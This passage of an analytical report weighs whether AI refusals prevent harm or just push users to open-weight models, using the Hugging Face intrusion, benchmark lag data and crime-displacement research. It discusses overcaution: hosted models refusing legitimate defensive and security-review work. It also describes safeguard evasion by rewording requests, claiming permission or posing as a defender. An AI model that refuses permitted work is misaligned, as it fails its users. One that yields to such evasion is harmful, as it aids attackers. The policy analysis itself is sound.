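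The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, which Zhipu had released only a month earlier, and ran a compressed copy published by the chipmaker Nvidia. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a technical timeline published on 27 July, reports that the intruders had split up, encrypted and compressed their messages. Decoding the messages revealed four times as many exposed secrets, such as passwords and access keys, as a simple search of the logs. In a passage reprinted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the company credits open-weight models, particularly GLM-5.2, with deciphering most of the encrypted material. It says the whole analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

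GLM-5.2 was therefore a good substitute for this job. Nobody ran the same logs through a version of Claude without the safeguards, so we can't tell whether *q′*, the substitute's usefulness to a legitimate user, was slightly below 1 or above it.

### Did the refusal put Hugging Face in danger?

Hugging Face says it used the substitute, GLM-5.2, to work out what had happened, but some reports made the model sound more important than it was. Soni and Singh wrote for Reuters that the company had used a Chinese model "to rein in a rogue agent", but staff removed the intruders by closing the flaws they had used, rebuilding the affected machines and revoking stolen credentials. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, wrote that the model helped to detect the breach. Hugging Face credits the detection to a system that uses language models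 to sort security alerts, and does not name the model behind it.

The refusal slowed Hugging Face's investigation but did not leave the company defenceless. A slower investigation can still be dangerous, because a company can't cancel all the stolen passwords and keys until it knows which ones were taken. OpenAI says Hugging Face had already begun containing the attack and reconstructing it when the two companies made contact, so the two jobs may have overlapped. It is unclear how much time the staff lost by starting with the hosted models.

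Hugging Face could also have prepared better. It joined Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI's verified-access programme for people who defend computer systems, only after the attack. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, rejects the idea that defenders should have to apply. Open models "let us do that work without asking anyone's permission", he told Fortune (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*).

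The company's other answer is about confidentiality. When it ran GLM-5.2 itself, neither the attack data nor the credentials in it left its own systems, an advantage that verified access to a hosted model can't offer. The earlier, blocked requests had gone to a provider's servers, presumably with some attack data in them. Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026), published on its site four days after the disclosure, gives instructions for doing so. The advice suits Hugging Face commercially because its business depends on open models, but the point about credentials is still valid.

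Delangue has called for defenders everywhere to have powerful models "without restrictions". The disclosure is more moderate and says the case is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

The attacker, unlike the defender, was unrestricted because OpenAI had deliberately reduced its models' refusals and switched off its filters for the test. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, calls the incident the strongest case yet that uneven access to models harms software security. This is evidence about legitimate users who switch. No criminal had got round a refusal or gone looking for a permissive model, so the incident can't be used to estimate *s*, the switching rate for harmful requests.

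### A security review that two coding agents didn't finish

The AI researcher Andrew Ng had a similar experience, though not in an emergency. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* (Ng, 2026) describes how he asked two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code (running Fable 5) and OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.6 Sol), to look for security flaws in OpenWorker, an open-source office assistant that he and a colleague had released the week before. Codex did a decent job of listing ways to attack the program but refused to continue past a certain point. Claude Code tried to move the work to a less capable model. Ng's team instead completed the review with two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2.

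Ng cannot think of any security benefit in refusing to help people find flaws in their own code. One possible benefit is stopping attackers, since the provider doesn't know whose code it is. OpenWorker's code is public, so an attacker could submit it with the same request. But if Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 were good enough for Ng's team, they would probably be good enough for an attacker who wanted a similar review. In that case, the refusals inconvenienced the developers and did little to hinder attackers.

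Ng writes that the open-weight models gave the team confidence in the program's security, but doesn't say how many flaws the models found or whether they missed any. Ng also campaigns for open models, and OpenWorker itself ran them for this review. Several security officers have told Ng that refusals frustrate them too, but Ng doesn't name them or say what they did next.

### Fiction, medicine and other subjects

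Outside security, there is better evidence of how often models refuse legitimate requests than of where people then go. *RefusalBench* measured such refusals in biology, but not what people do afterwards. The unauthorised platform that Anthropic described switched to a competitor's model when Claude would refuse. Some of the scientists using it were probably doing legitimate work, but Anthropic didn't report how many.

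In medicine, refusals may drive users to other models much less often, since the commercial models tested in *HealMed* refused almost nothing. But a general medical test may not contain many questions about lethal doses or drug abuse, which an emergency doctor or a toxicologist would ask more often.

People who study extremism could easily have the same problem as Hugging Face. To translate a manifesto or sort recruitment posts by theme, they have to submit the material itself, and a filter applied only to the text can't distinguish a researcher from a recruiter. But they might lose less by switching models, because many modest open-weight models can translate and sort text, while reconstructing a break-in from thousands of encrypted messages takes a much stronger one.

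Blocked creative writing was among the complaints in the survey by Awan and colleagues. A novelist may lose more by switching models than either of these groups. If one model refuses to write a violent chapter, another can write it, but perhaps in a different style and without the earlier conversation about the plot. How useful a substitute is therefore depends on the user's purpose as well as the two models' abilities.

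### The costs of going elsewhere

The most obvious harm to refused users is lost time, and the evidence for it is mainly accounts like these two. Hugging Face estimated that the models saved days of work, which suggests how much time a company with no substitute could lose. Hugging Face was unusually well placed because running AI models is its business. In the comments on its disclosure, one reader asked whether smaller companies without expensive servers would be helpless in the same situation, and another replied that four desktop AI computers would be enough to run GLM-5.2. A company would still have to buy the machines and learn to use them, preferably before a break-in. SANS, which trains security professionals, expects this slowdown to be the first thing heads of security recognise in the story.

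A refusal can also put a customer's access at risk. Delangue warns that a provider could flag a defender's account during an attack, although Hugging Face reports only that its requests were blocked.

Another drawback is that the work moves to a model that nobody monitors or updates. The lack of monitoring doesn't in itself harm an honest user, and it protected Hugging Face's confidential data. But the user becomes responsible for installing newer versions and finding faults that a provider would otherwise look for. Sherman, who defends American companies' access to Chinese models, accepts that such models could contain backdoors, which are hidden flaws that someone could exploit later. Neither Hugging Face nor Ng reports any harm of this kind.

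The provider also loses a chance to correct its filters when users switch to another model without complaining. Hugging Face, by contrast, told the providers what had gone wrong.

A refusal can also lead users to bypass hosted models for later tasks. A company that has followed Hugging Face's advice and set up its own model has less reason to try a hosted one first next time. Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf wants developers to go further and build open-weight models specifically for defence, according to the Chinese news report *被OpenAI的AI攻破之后，Hugging Face创始人刊文* (鲍). Attackers could also download those models.

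There is less evidence that cautious providers lose much business. Soni and Singh report fears that American safeguards will drive customers to Chinese rivals. They note that GLM-5.2 had climbed OpenRouter's usage charts and that Zhipu's share price had risen nearly ninefold since January. Neither gain shows that refusals drove customers away, because the share price rise is measured from six months before Hugging Face's disclosure, and GLM-5.2 was also cheap and good at programming.

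Hugging Face and Ng each moved a particular task to open-weight models, but neither reports giving up hosted models altogether. Hugging Face joined OpenAI's programme within days. A provider might therefore lose its security customers' most sensitive work and keep the rest, though it could lose the rest too if those customers preferred to buy everything from one company.

David Sacks, who formerly advised the Trump administration on AI, goes further. He sees no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models will do, because he thinks the limits only make American companies less competitive. This argument is strongest where the Chinese model is as good as the American one. American companies also had reason to worry about being too permissive. In June the administration had blocked the distribution of Fable 5 after reports that someone had bypassed its safeguards on hacking,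 only weeks before those safeguards stopped Hugging Face.

### Verified access

A provider that can't tell a defender from an attacker by the request can check who is asking. OpenAI, for example, lets defenders apply for "trusted access". It announced Hugging Face's admission on 21 July, five days after the disclosure, so the process took less than a week. Other applicants may wait longer, because Hugging Face's case was unusual: OpenAI's own models had just broken into its systems. OpenAI says it is helping Hugging Face use the models to improve its defences, but doesn't specify which refusals it has lifted.

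Anthropic was more selective with Claude Mythos Preview, its first model able to build sophisticated attacks from start to finish. It gave the model only to trusted defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing. According to Fasano and colleagues, these defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. This suggests that such access can be very useful, but it doesn't show how many of the flaws the same people would have found with an ordinary model, or how many defenders needed access and didn't get it. Delangue's complaint is that powerful models go to "a few selected ones".

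It is uncertain whether verified access would have kept Hugging Face from switching. Anthropic's models blocked its requests, so OpenAI's programme would have helped only by giving it a different hosted model. By Wolf's account, the staff were also using a commercial security product built on Claude Code. If so, Anthropic would have had to grant any special permission through the product's maker, which would then have had to pass it on to the right customer.

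Attackers could also use stolen accounts to reach hosted models with fewer refusals. The intruders at Hugging Face collected passwords and access keys, and if one of those keys had opened such a model, they could have used it. A provider can reduce this risk by tying access to particular machines and monitoring how customers use it, although stricter checks make the programme slower to join and harder to use in an emergency.

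The formula for wrongful refusals shows how much these checks could matter. In the invented example with ten wrongful refusals for every harmful request blocked, the rule was worth having only if a harmful request did more than 54 times as much harm as a legitimate one did good. If verification spared six in ten of the wrongly refused users, that threshold would fall to about 22. But if a few attackers who together account for half of the expected harm also got verified accounts, the refusals would prevent half as much harm, and the threshold would rise to about 43.

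Attackers have good reason to pose as defenders. Soni and Singh note that in recent break-ins, attackers tricked models into believing that the work was defensive. An identity check is harder to fool than a model that accepts a one-sentence explanation, but the most dangerous attackers can also obtain the most convincing false identities.

Shrenik Kothari, a financial analyst quoted by Soni and Singh, recommends replacing a single refusal policy for everyone with "controlled capability allocation". Providers would give different customers access to different model capabilities and keep their safeguards for the rest. This suits established security teams much better than students or volunteer maintainers of free software, who may have no employer to vouch for them.

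### Sending the request to an older model

Anthropic also uses a method that users don't have to apply for. When its filters detect a request to Fable 5 about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or one that seems intended to copy the model's abilities, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. According to Anthropic's announcement, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, users are told whenever this happens. The company argues that an answer from Opus is far better than a refusal. In early data, more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback.

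That figure covers all sessions, so it is weak evidence about security work. If one session in twenty concerned security, Fable could hand over nearly all of those and the figure would still be correct. The figure also doesn't show how many of the requests Fable handed over were legitimate, or whether Opus then answered them.

A fallback model keeps customers only if it will do the task and they expect it to do the task well. Hugging Face tried both Opus and Fable, and the safeguards on both got in the way. Ng's team could have continued with an older, less capable model but switched to open-weight models, so nobody found out whether the older model would have been good enough.

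In principle, though, the method can be better than a refusal for everyone except attackers. Suppose that the older model has a relative usefulness of 0.8, that it answers, and that everyone who can't get a full-strength answer by rewording accepts it. In the invented example of wrongful refusals, the loss to legitimate users falls from 51.5% of the benefit to 16%. For harmful users, the result depends on what else they could have used:

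| Invented case | Harm prevented by refusing | Harm prevented by the older model |
|---|---|---|
| Good substitute elsewhere | 9.5% | 19% |
| Weak substitute elsewhere | 83% | 19% |

In the good-substitute case, falling back to an older model prevents twice as much harm as refusing, because it keeps users from going to a better model elsewhere. The provider can also keep monitoring them. This advantage disappears if users reject the older model and leave anyway. In the weak-substitute case, the provider's older model supplies most of the help that a refusal would have withheld.

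A provider could therefore choose a fallback that is no more useful for harmful purposes than the permissive models already available. Skilled attackers would gain nothing they couldn't get elsewhere, but the fallback might help casual attackers, some of whom would have given up after a refusal. The provider would also have to revise its choice as other companies' models improved.

### Partial answers

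A model can also give the safe part of an answer and withhold the rest. Codex did something like this for Ng when it listed the possible attacks on OpenWorker and then stopped. The list was useful, but a developer also needs to know which of those attacks would work, which can mean trying them. Ng's team took that part of the job elsewhere.

A partial answer might have been enough for Hugging Face. A model could have decoded the intruders' messages and listed the stolen credentials while refusing to improve or extend the attack code. A provider can tell these requests apart more easily than it can tell a defender from an attacker, because it can check what the model is about to produce. But if a filter blocks the request because the logs contain malicious code, the model never reads them and can't give even a partial answer. To help incident responders, providers would have to relax their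 checks on what customers send and rely more on checking what the model writes back.

Partial answers also make it easier to combine a strict model with a permissive one, as Jones and colleagues did in their experiment. An attacker could get a list of a program's weak points from the strict model and take it to the permissive one. The strict model's provider would see a customer accept a limited answer and leave, whether that customer was repairing the program or attacking it.

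## How far permissive models trail the most capable ones

How much a refused user loses by switching to a weaker model depends on the task. The weaker model's relative usefulness, *q* in the formula, is close to 1 for tasks both models can do and close to 0 for tasks only the best models can do, even if the weaker model is just a few months behind.

Open-weight models tend to reach a given level of capability some months after the best closed ones, a delay known as the capability lag. A refusal that covers a new capability may therefore prevent a lot of harm at first and much less later. In the invented weak-substitute case, if the substitute's relative usefulness rose from 0.2 to 0.95 after six months, the refusal would prevent about 60% of the harm in the first year and 38% in each later year.

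Those six months help most when people can use them to prepare. A company that fixes a security flaw in time is safe from anyone who later gets a model able to exploit it. A person whose photographs are online has no comparable way to prepare for better tools for making fake nude images.

### How AISI measured the lag in hacking

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first comparison of open-weight and closed models on hacking. Testers gave two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two kinds of test and looked for older closed models that did equally well.

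One kind consists of 70 narrow tasks, such as attacking a website or working out what a program does without its source code. The easiest 18 suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest eight call for ten years or more in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

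The other kind of test is a simulated attack on a company network. The main one, The Last Ones, has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and has to plan the rest of the attack itself. Averaged over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models at hacking even when it was new.

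AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the most capable models by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The new range fits GLM-5.2 but not DeepSeek V4-Pro on the simulated network, where the lag must be more than seven months, so the narrowing depends partly on which open-weight model is used for the comparison. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than narrow tasks. It also can't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked a hacking skill or because it couldn't keep following a long plan. The testers did not tune the open-weight models for these tests, so a determined user might get somewhat better results.

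Lower prices partly make up for the permissive models' weaker performance. One run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could run the DeepSeek model 71 times. Repeated runs would help if the model failed by chance, but not if it never managed a particular step. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally declined a task, but this hardly got in the way because the testers asked again.

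### Results since then

Kimi K3 came out in the same month. AISI tested it jointly with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows how much the estimated lag depends on the measure used. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. But it also completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Claude Mythos Preview was the first closed model to do that, in a result AISI reported in April. The lag was therefore about three months when measured by a single success, but longer when measured by reliability, since the best closed models succeeded in six or seven attempts out of ten.

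The two institutes also used ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks based on real flaws in the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. The model has to build an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw, and scores points for each stage it reaches. Kimi K3 scored 32%. The leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Dividing Kimi K3's score by that average would put *q* at 0.42. The last and most serious stage is running the attacker's own code on the target. The best US models reached it in 20 of the 41 tasks on average. Kimi K3 reached it in none, so *q* would be zero for an attacker who needs that stage.

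In August Zhipu announced GLM-5.3. It has the same base model as GLM-5.2, so all of the improvement comes from later training. Zhipu's model card for *GLM-5.3* compares it with two closed models:

| Test | What the model has to do | GLM-5.3 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Find known flaws | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | Build exploits for browser flaws | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
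| ExploitGym, six-hour limit | Build exploits (869 tasks) | 130 solved | 247 solved | 293 solved |

(eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* attributes the CyberGym and ExploitBench scores in the Fable 5 column to Mythos 5, so it isn't certain which of Anthropic's models they belong to.)

GLM-5.3 looks like a perfect substitute for finding known flaws, but it is about 70% as good on ExploitBench and only about half as good on ExploitGym. Test scores don't measure harm, so these ratios are at best a rough guide to *q*. They do show that one model can have very different values of *q* for two parts of the same attack. GLM-5.2 had scored 24.4% on ExploitBench just two months earlier, so *q* can also change quickly.

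An outside estimate puts GLM-5.3 further behind than Zhipu's best results suggest. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an Epoch AI index that combines hacking tests, and finds GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. But in a private test described in a security company's post, *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled*, the older GLM 5.1 beat Opus 4.6 at finding and exploiting flaws the company had previously discovered, including one at a large American bank. The test had only ten scenarios. However, an attacker just needs a model that works on a particular target, and for some targets there may be no lag.

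Meanwhile, the best closed models have improved again. AISI has built a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models, with their hacking safeguards switched off, solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GLM-5.3 is worse than Sol at building exploits, so it would probably fail too. If OpenAI refuses to help with an attack this difficult, there may currently be no downloadable model that can help instead.

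### The lag in general ability

Estimates of the lag in general ability are similar or a little shorter. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates it at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete. Mozilla, which promotes open models, adds that either kind of model is adequate for tasks under eight hours.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days between the release of each open-weight model's weights and the earlier release of the first closed model with an equal score on a general index. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind.

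| Source | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Narrow hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Narrow hacking tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated networks | More than 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking index | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General index | 64 days |
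| Raschka | Amazon Ergo | General index | 175 days |

An open-weight model's lag is shortest on its release day and grows until a better open-weight model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag grew from 64 days at release to 93 by 3 December, when no better open-weight model had yet appeared. A user refused by a provider on an ordinary day therefore faces a somewhat larger gap than the release-day figures suggest. Raschka also counts only publicly available models, and companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they did not release. When a developer holds a model back, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, its abilities are unavailable to refused users and everyone else.

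### Models that fit on a laptop

All these figures describe very large models. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, which would take up about 377 GB even at 4 bits each, far more than a gaming graphics card can hold. CAISI ran the similar GLM-5.2 on data-centre chips. The most common uncensored models have around 8 billion parameters, so a person who runs one at home is much further behind than the four to seven months that AISI measured.

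The best measure of this second gap is more than a year old and covers general ability. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that the best models able to run on a single top gaming card matched the leading models of six to twelve months earlier. The typical uncensored model probably lags further, because a top gaming card can hold a model several times larger than 8 billion parameters. Epoch AI also warned that developers of small models are more likely to tune them to do well on tests, which would make the real lag longer than estimated.

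There is even less evidence on hacking. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, Mistral 7B alone did about as well as the much larger Mixtral 8x7B, so size isn't the only factor. But that was a programming exercise. Attacking a network takes hours of planning, and even DeepSeek V4-Pro, a large model, did much worse at that than at narrow tasks. AISI could easily measure the gap directly by giving its 70 narrow tasks to the two or three most downloaded uncensored models that run on a laptop, then finding the oldest closed model that does equally well.

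The second gap limits fewer people than the hardware requirements suggest, because refused users can run a model on someone else's hardware. The start-up selling an altered GLM-5.3 from $20 a month gives its customers most of what the best open-weight model can do. The gap mainly limits people who insist on keeping everything on their own computer, and casual users who take the first uncensored model they find.

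### Which harms need the best models

The lag matters only for tasks that the older or smaller model can't yet do well enough. Permissive models have long been capable enough to help with some kinds of harm.

| Kind of harm | Is the substitute nearly as useful? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual or abusive images | Probably | Widespread use, but no side-by-side test |
| Scam text | Probably, for single messages | Expert opinion |
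| Cyberattack | For finding known flaws, yes; for difficult exploits, no | Direct tests |
| Biology | Unknown | Tests of general science only |

A fake sexual image of a real person harms them once they are recognisable. A stronger model might produce a more polished picture, but a cruder one would do almost as much harm. When one site banned thousands of image models that imitate real people, users evidently thought the models good enough to upload elsewhere. This is evidence of demand, not a measurement of quality, but it suggests that *q* is close to 1. If so, a refusal by one hosted image service prevents harm mainly when the person who asked gives up.

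The evidence on scam text is an analyst's judgement. Roye Bass of the security company Halcyon told Axios (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*) that criminals can run GLM-5.2 themselves to produce phishing emails and fraud scripts. That is easy to believe, since a convincing email is a few paragraphs long and much smaller models write fluently. Other scams are harder to run. The studio behind the deceptive dating apps had Claude play thousands of invented people, and a small model might contradict itself over weeks of messages or sound odd in a less common language. *q* could be well below 1 for such scams, but nobody seems to have tested it.

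Cyberattack is the only one of the four with direct comparisons, and its value of *q* depends on what the attacker needs. An attacker looking for known flaws loses almost nothing by switching to GLM-5.3, but one who needs a working exploit for a well-defended target loses a good deal. Many real targets are poorly defended, however, and the uncensored model in the Talos logs was good enough to steal a database. Attackers also get less out of models than tests show is possible. Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security told Axios that many of the AI-made exploits seen so far aren't very good, and that criminals lack the skill to use the models on a large scale. For those criminals, a better model might add less harm than the test scores suggest.

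In biology, the available tests don't measure practical skill or the ability to find out why an experiment failed, and laboratory work depends on both. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, on which GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and three leading US models scored between 90.9% and 95.5%. On a harder science test the gap was wider, 74.5% against 79–83%. If general knowledge were all that a would-be attacker needed from a model, *q* would be high.

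CAISI asked the models sensitive biological questions, and GLM-5.2 answered more often and in more detail than the US models. The tests didn't check whether the answers were correct, so a detailed wrong answer would count as much as a detailed correct one, even though it could set an attacker back. *q* for biology could therefore be anywhere from low to nearly 1, and biology is also the subject in which the harm at stake, *h*, could be largest.

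### Weakening a model before release

The developer of an open-weight model can try to make it less capable of causing harm before releasing it. This lowers *q* for every provider whose refused users might switch to that model.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the company noticed that the model got steadily better at hacking during this training, and traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security tasks among the problems the model practised on. Moonshot removed both from the training of the version it planned to release and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

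It then tested the effect on recently disclosed flaws in widely used software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to run its own code on the target. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

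The comparison is valuable because developers rarely publish one, but the reduction it shows is small. Training without the removal would have raised the score by 57 points, and the removal reduced that gain by about a sixth. Much of the skill evidently comes from learning to program well, which Moonshot did not want to prevent. The 81% also shouldn't be read as a success rate against real targets. Kimi K3 solved a third of Moonshot's tasks by running its own code but never did so on ExploitBench, so Moonshot's tasks are probably easier.

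A user whose request is refused can also switch to another model. Moonshot reports that the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test. If Moonshot had removed nothing, the better of the two models would have scored 90.5%. With the removal, the better score is 85.7%, so switching to DeepSeek undoes half of the reduction. To lower *q* much further, other developers would have to make the same removal, which is the same problem as with providers A, B and C.

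Filtering works better for biology, at least in some experiments. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data without text related to biological threats. The models knew much less about the subject and were no worse at unrelated tasks. They were also resistant to further training on up to 300 million tokens of such text, intended to restore the knowledge. Makers of uncensored models can undo a trained refusal with far less computation.

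The difference from Moonshot's result probably comes from what each developer removed and when. Dangerous biology includes facts that appear in a limited set of documents, and a model that isn't trained on those documents doesn't learn them, whereas hacking draws on general programming skill. Moonshot also started from Kimi K3, which had presumably already been trained on plenty of security material. Filtering in biology still has clear limits. The models in *Deep Ignorance* could use the missing information when someone supplied it in the prompt, so a person who finds the right papers can get round the filter. A larger model may also infer some of what was removed from its training data. The attempt on gpt-oss that Casper and colleagues mention did not work.

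Filtering lowers *q′*, the substitute's usefulness to legitimate users, along with *q*. Hugging Face, for example, relied on GLM-5.2's knowledge of attacks to investigate an attack. Moonshot defends releasing a model that can still hack by arguing that open access helps people who check old software that seldom gets a security review.

Zhipu instead held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it worked on safety, and let selected security partners use the model in the meantime, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. The partners could look for flaws before everyone else had the model, but two weeks is short compared with a lag of several months, and many organisations take more than two weeks to install a fix.

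## The argument that refused users simply go elsewhere, tested against other fields

Some critics object that refusals only send people to another model. Their argument has three premises:

- Other models will answer the request.
- Anyone determined enough will find one of those models.
- The answer will be good enough for what the person wants to do.

If all of this is true, every refused user switches (*s* = 1), the substitute is as useful as the original (*q* = 1), and refusing prevents no harm. But small exceptions add up. If 90% of users switch to a model that is 90% as useful, and the rest give up, the refusal still prevents 19% of the harm.

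Researchers in other fields have measured how often people go elsewhere when police, websites or courts block something they want to do. They call it displacement when the blocked behaviour moves to another place, time or method.

### The argument applied to hacking

Uren (2026) makes this argument about hacking in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. The article appeared in June on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, while Anthropic was restricting access to its Mythos models. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, had just warned that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. Uren agrees and thinks nobody can now keep these capabilities away from criminals.

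Uren's evidence is that open-weight models are already very useful to attackers. An independent evaluation found that Kimi 2.5 was competitive with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on structured security tasks, though it was worse at finding and exploiting flaws. Uren also describes a hacker who broke into at least 14 companies using Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The hacker wasn't very skilled, and had even edited a CV on the machine that launched the attacks. Uren argues that the same person could now do as much at home with an open-weight model. Uren concludes that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle", so governments should worry less about guardrails and export bans and more about making computer systems harder to break into.

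This argument is persuasive for what Uren calls "workaday hacking". It is weaker for Mythos, because Uren accepts that attackers can't simply ask an open-weight model to run a whole campaign, and the best closed models were still some months ahead. Uren's advice is for a future where everyone has a model as good as Mythos 5 on their desk. Until then, restricting the best models gives defenders time to do what Uren recommends.

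The hacker also got around refusals without switching models. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one request as a breach of its rules and Opus flagged nine. Each time, the hacker worded the request less aggressively, claimed to have permission, and got the help. This harm wasn't displaced to another model, so it counts towards *b* in the formula, not *s*.

Later in the same newsletter, Uren is much less pessimistic about displacement when he discusses police operations against criminal software. In May 2024, police disrupted Bumblebee, a program that installs other malware, but it was back by October. After police took down other malware, some criminals moved to a password-stealing program called Rhadamanthys, until police took that down too. But the security company Proofpoint found that criminals had to spend time and effort rebuilding their attacks, and that the operations made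 them trust one another less. Uren compares the operations to mowing a lawn, because they are worth doing even though they have to be repeated.

The same could be true of refusals if criminals find it difficult or expensive enough to switch models. An important difference is that nobody can shut down a model people have already downloaded, the way police could shut down Rhadamanthys after criminals had moved to it.

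### Crime prevention

Criminologists usually estimate displacement by counting crimes before and after a new measure in three places: the target area, the area around it, and a similar area elsewhere. Suppose burglaries fall from 100 to 60 in the target area, rise from 100 to 110 around it, and stay the same in the comparison area. Ten of the 40 burglaries that disappeared from the target area have probably moved next door, so displacement is 25% and the measure has prevented 30 burglaries. Because the method counts crimes rather than criminals, the 25% corresponds to *sq* in the formula, the share of the harm that happens elsewhere, and not to the switching rate alone.

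In 2009 Guerette and Bowers reviewed more than 200 evaluations of measures that make a crime harder, riskier or less rewarding, such as better locks. Of these, 102 gave some information about displacement, with 574 separate checks in total. The review found signs of displacement in 26% of the checks and the opposite, an improvement beyond the places or targets the measure was meant to protect, in 27%. In the 13 studies with enough data to estimate the size of the effect, any displacement was on average smaller than the reduction in crime.

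According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which publishes guidance for police, two reviewers recorded whether each check was "consistent with" displacement. The 26% is therefore a share of checks, not of crimes. The Center recommends using the figures only as a general guide.

Later reviews agree with this one. A meta-analysis of 16 evaluations of policing aimed at particular places found that nearby areas were at least as likely to improve as to get worse. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits in large-scale geographic areas* covered 43 studies of larger areas, where researchers can detect crime that moves farther, and also found displacement uncommon.

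Clarke and Weisburd, in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, offer two explanations for why crime also falls in nearby areas. Offenders don't know exactly how far the extra risk extends, and they may overestimate how much harder crime has become. Something similar could happen with AI if a person refused by one chatbot assumes that the others have the same rules. But that person can check by asking another chatbot, which takes a few seconds, whereas a burglar who tests a guess about police patrols risks arrest.

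Interviews with offenders also suggest that many don't look for an alternative. In one study from the 1980s, 43% of burglars said they would look for another target if something stopped them from committing a burglary. Some took the setback as a sign of bad luck and stopped for the day. After a police crackdown in a London park, women selling sex there said they had given up because the obvious alternative was too far away.

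This research has gaps that matter for AI. Most studies look only at neighbouring areas and for a short time, so they could miss crimes that moved further away or came back later. They also cover changes of place much more than other kinds of displacement. Guerette and Bowers found signs of displacement in 23% of checks for changes of place, but in 33% of checks for changes of target and 36% for changes of time.

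A user who switches models is most like a burglar who changes method, and researchers have rarely measured that kind of change well. In one of the better studies, gates blocked the alleys behind a group of houses. After a delay, burglars began to use the front door more often, but total burglaries still fell substantially.

### Banned communities on Reddit

In 2015 Reddit banned several of its thousands of discussion forums for harassment. In *You Can't Stay Here*, Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017) studied the former users of two: FatPeopleHate, which mocked fat people, and a racist forum. They matched each user with a similar Reddit user who hadn't posted in the banned forum. After the ban, 21% of FatPeopleHate's users stopped posting on Reddit, compared with 10% of the matched group. For the racist forum, the figures were 19% and 16%.

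Those who stayed used at least 80% less hate speech than before, relative to the matched users. The researchers measured this with lists of hateful words typical of the two forums. On longer, automatically generated lists, the fall was 82% for FatPeopleHate and 59% for the racist forum. Part of the fall may have come from people dropping a forum's slang without changing their views, but hate speech didn't rise significantly in the Reddit forums they moved to. The ban therefore worked for Reddit, although Chandrasekharan and colleagues warn that it may have moved the behaviour to other sites.

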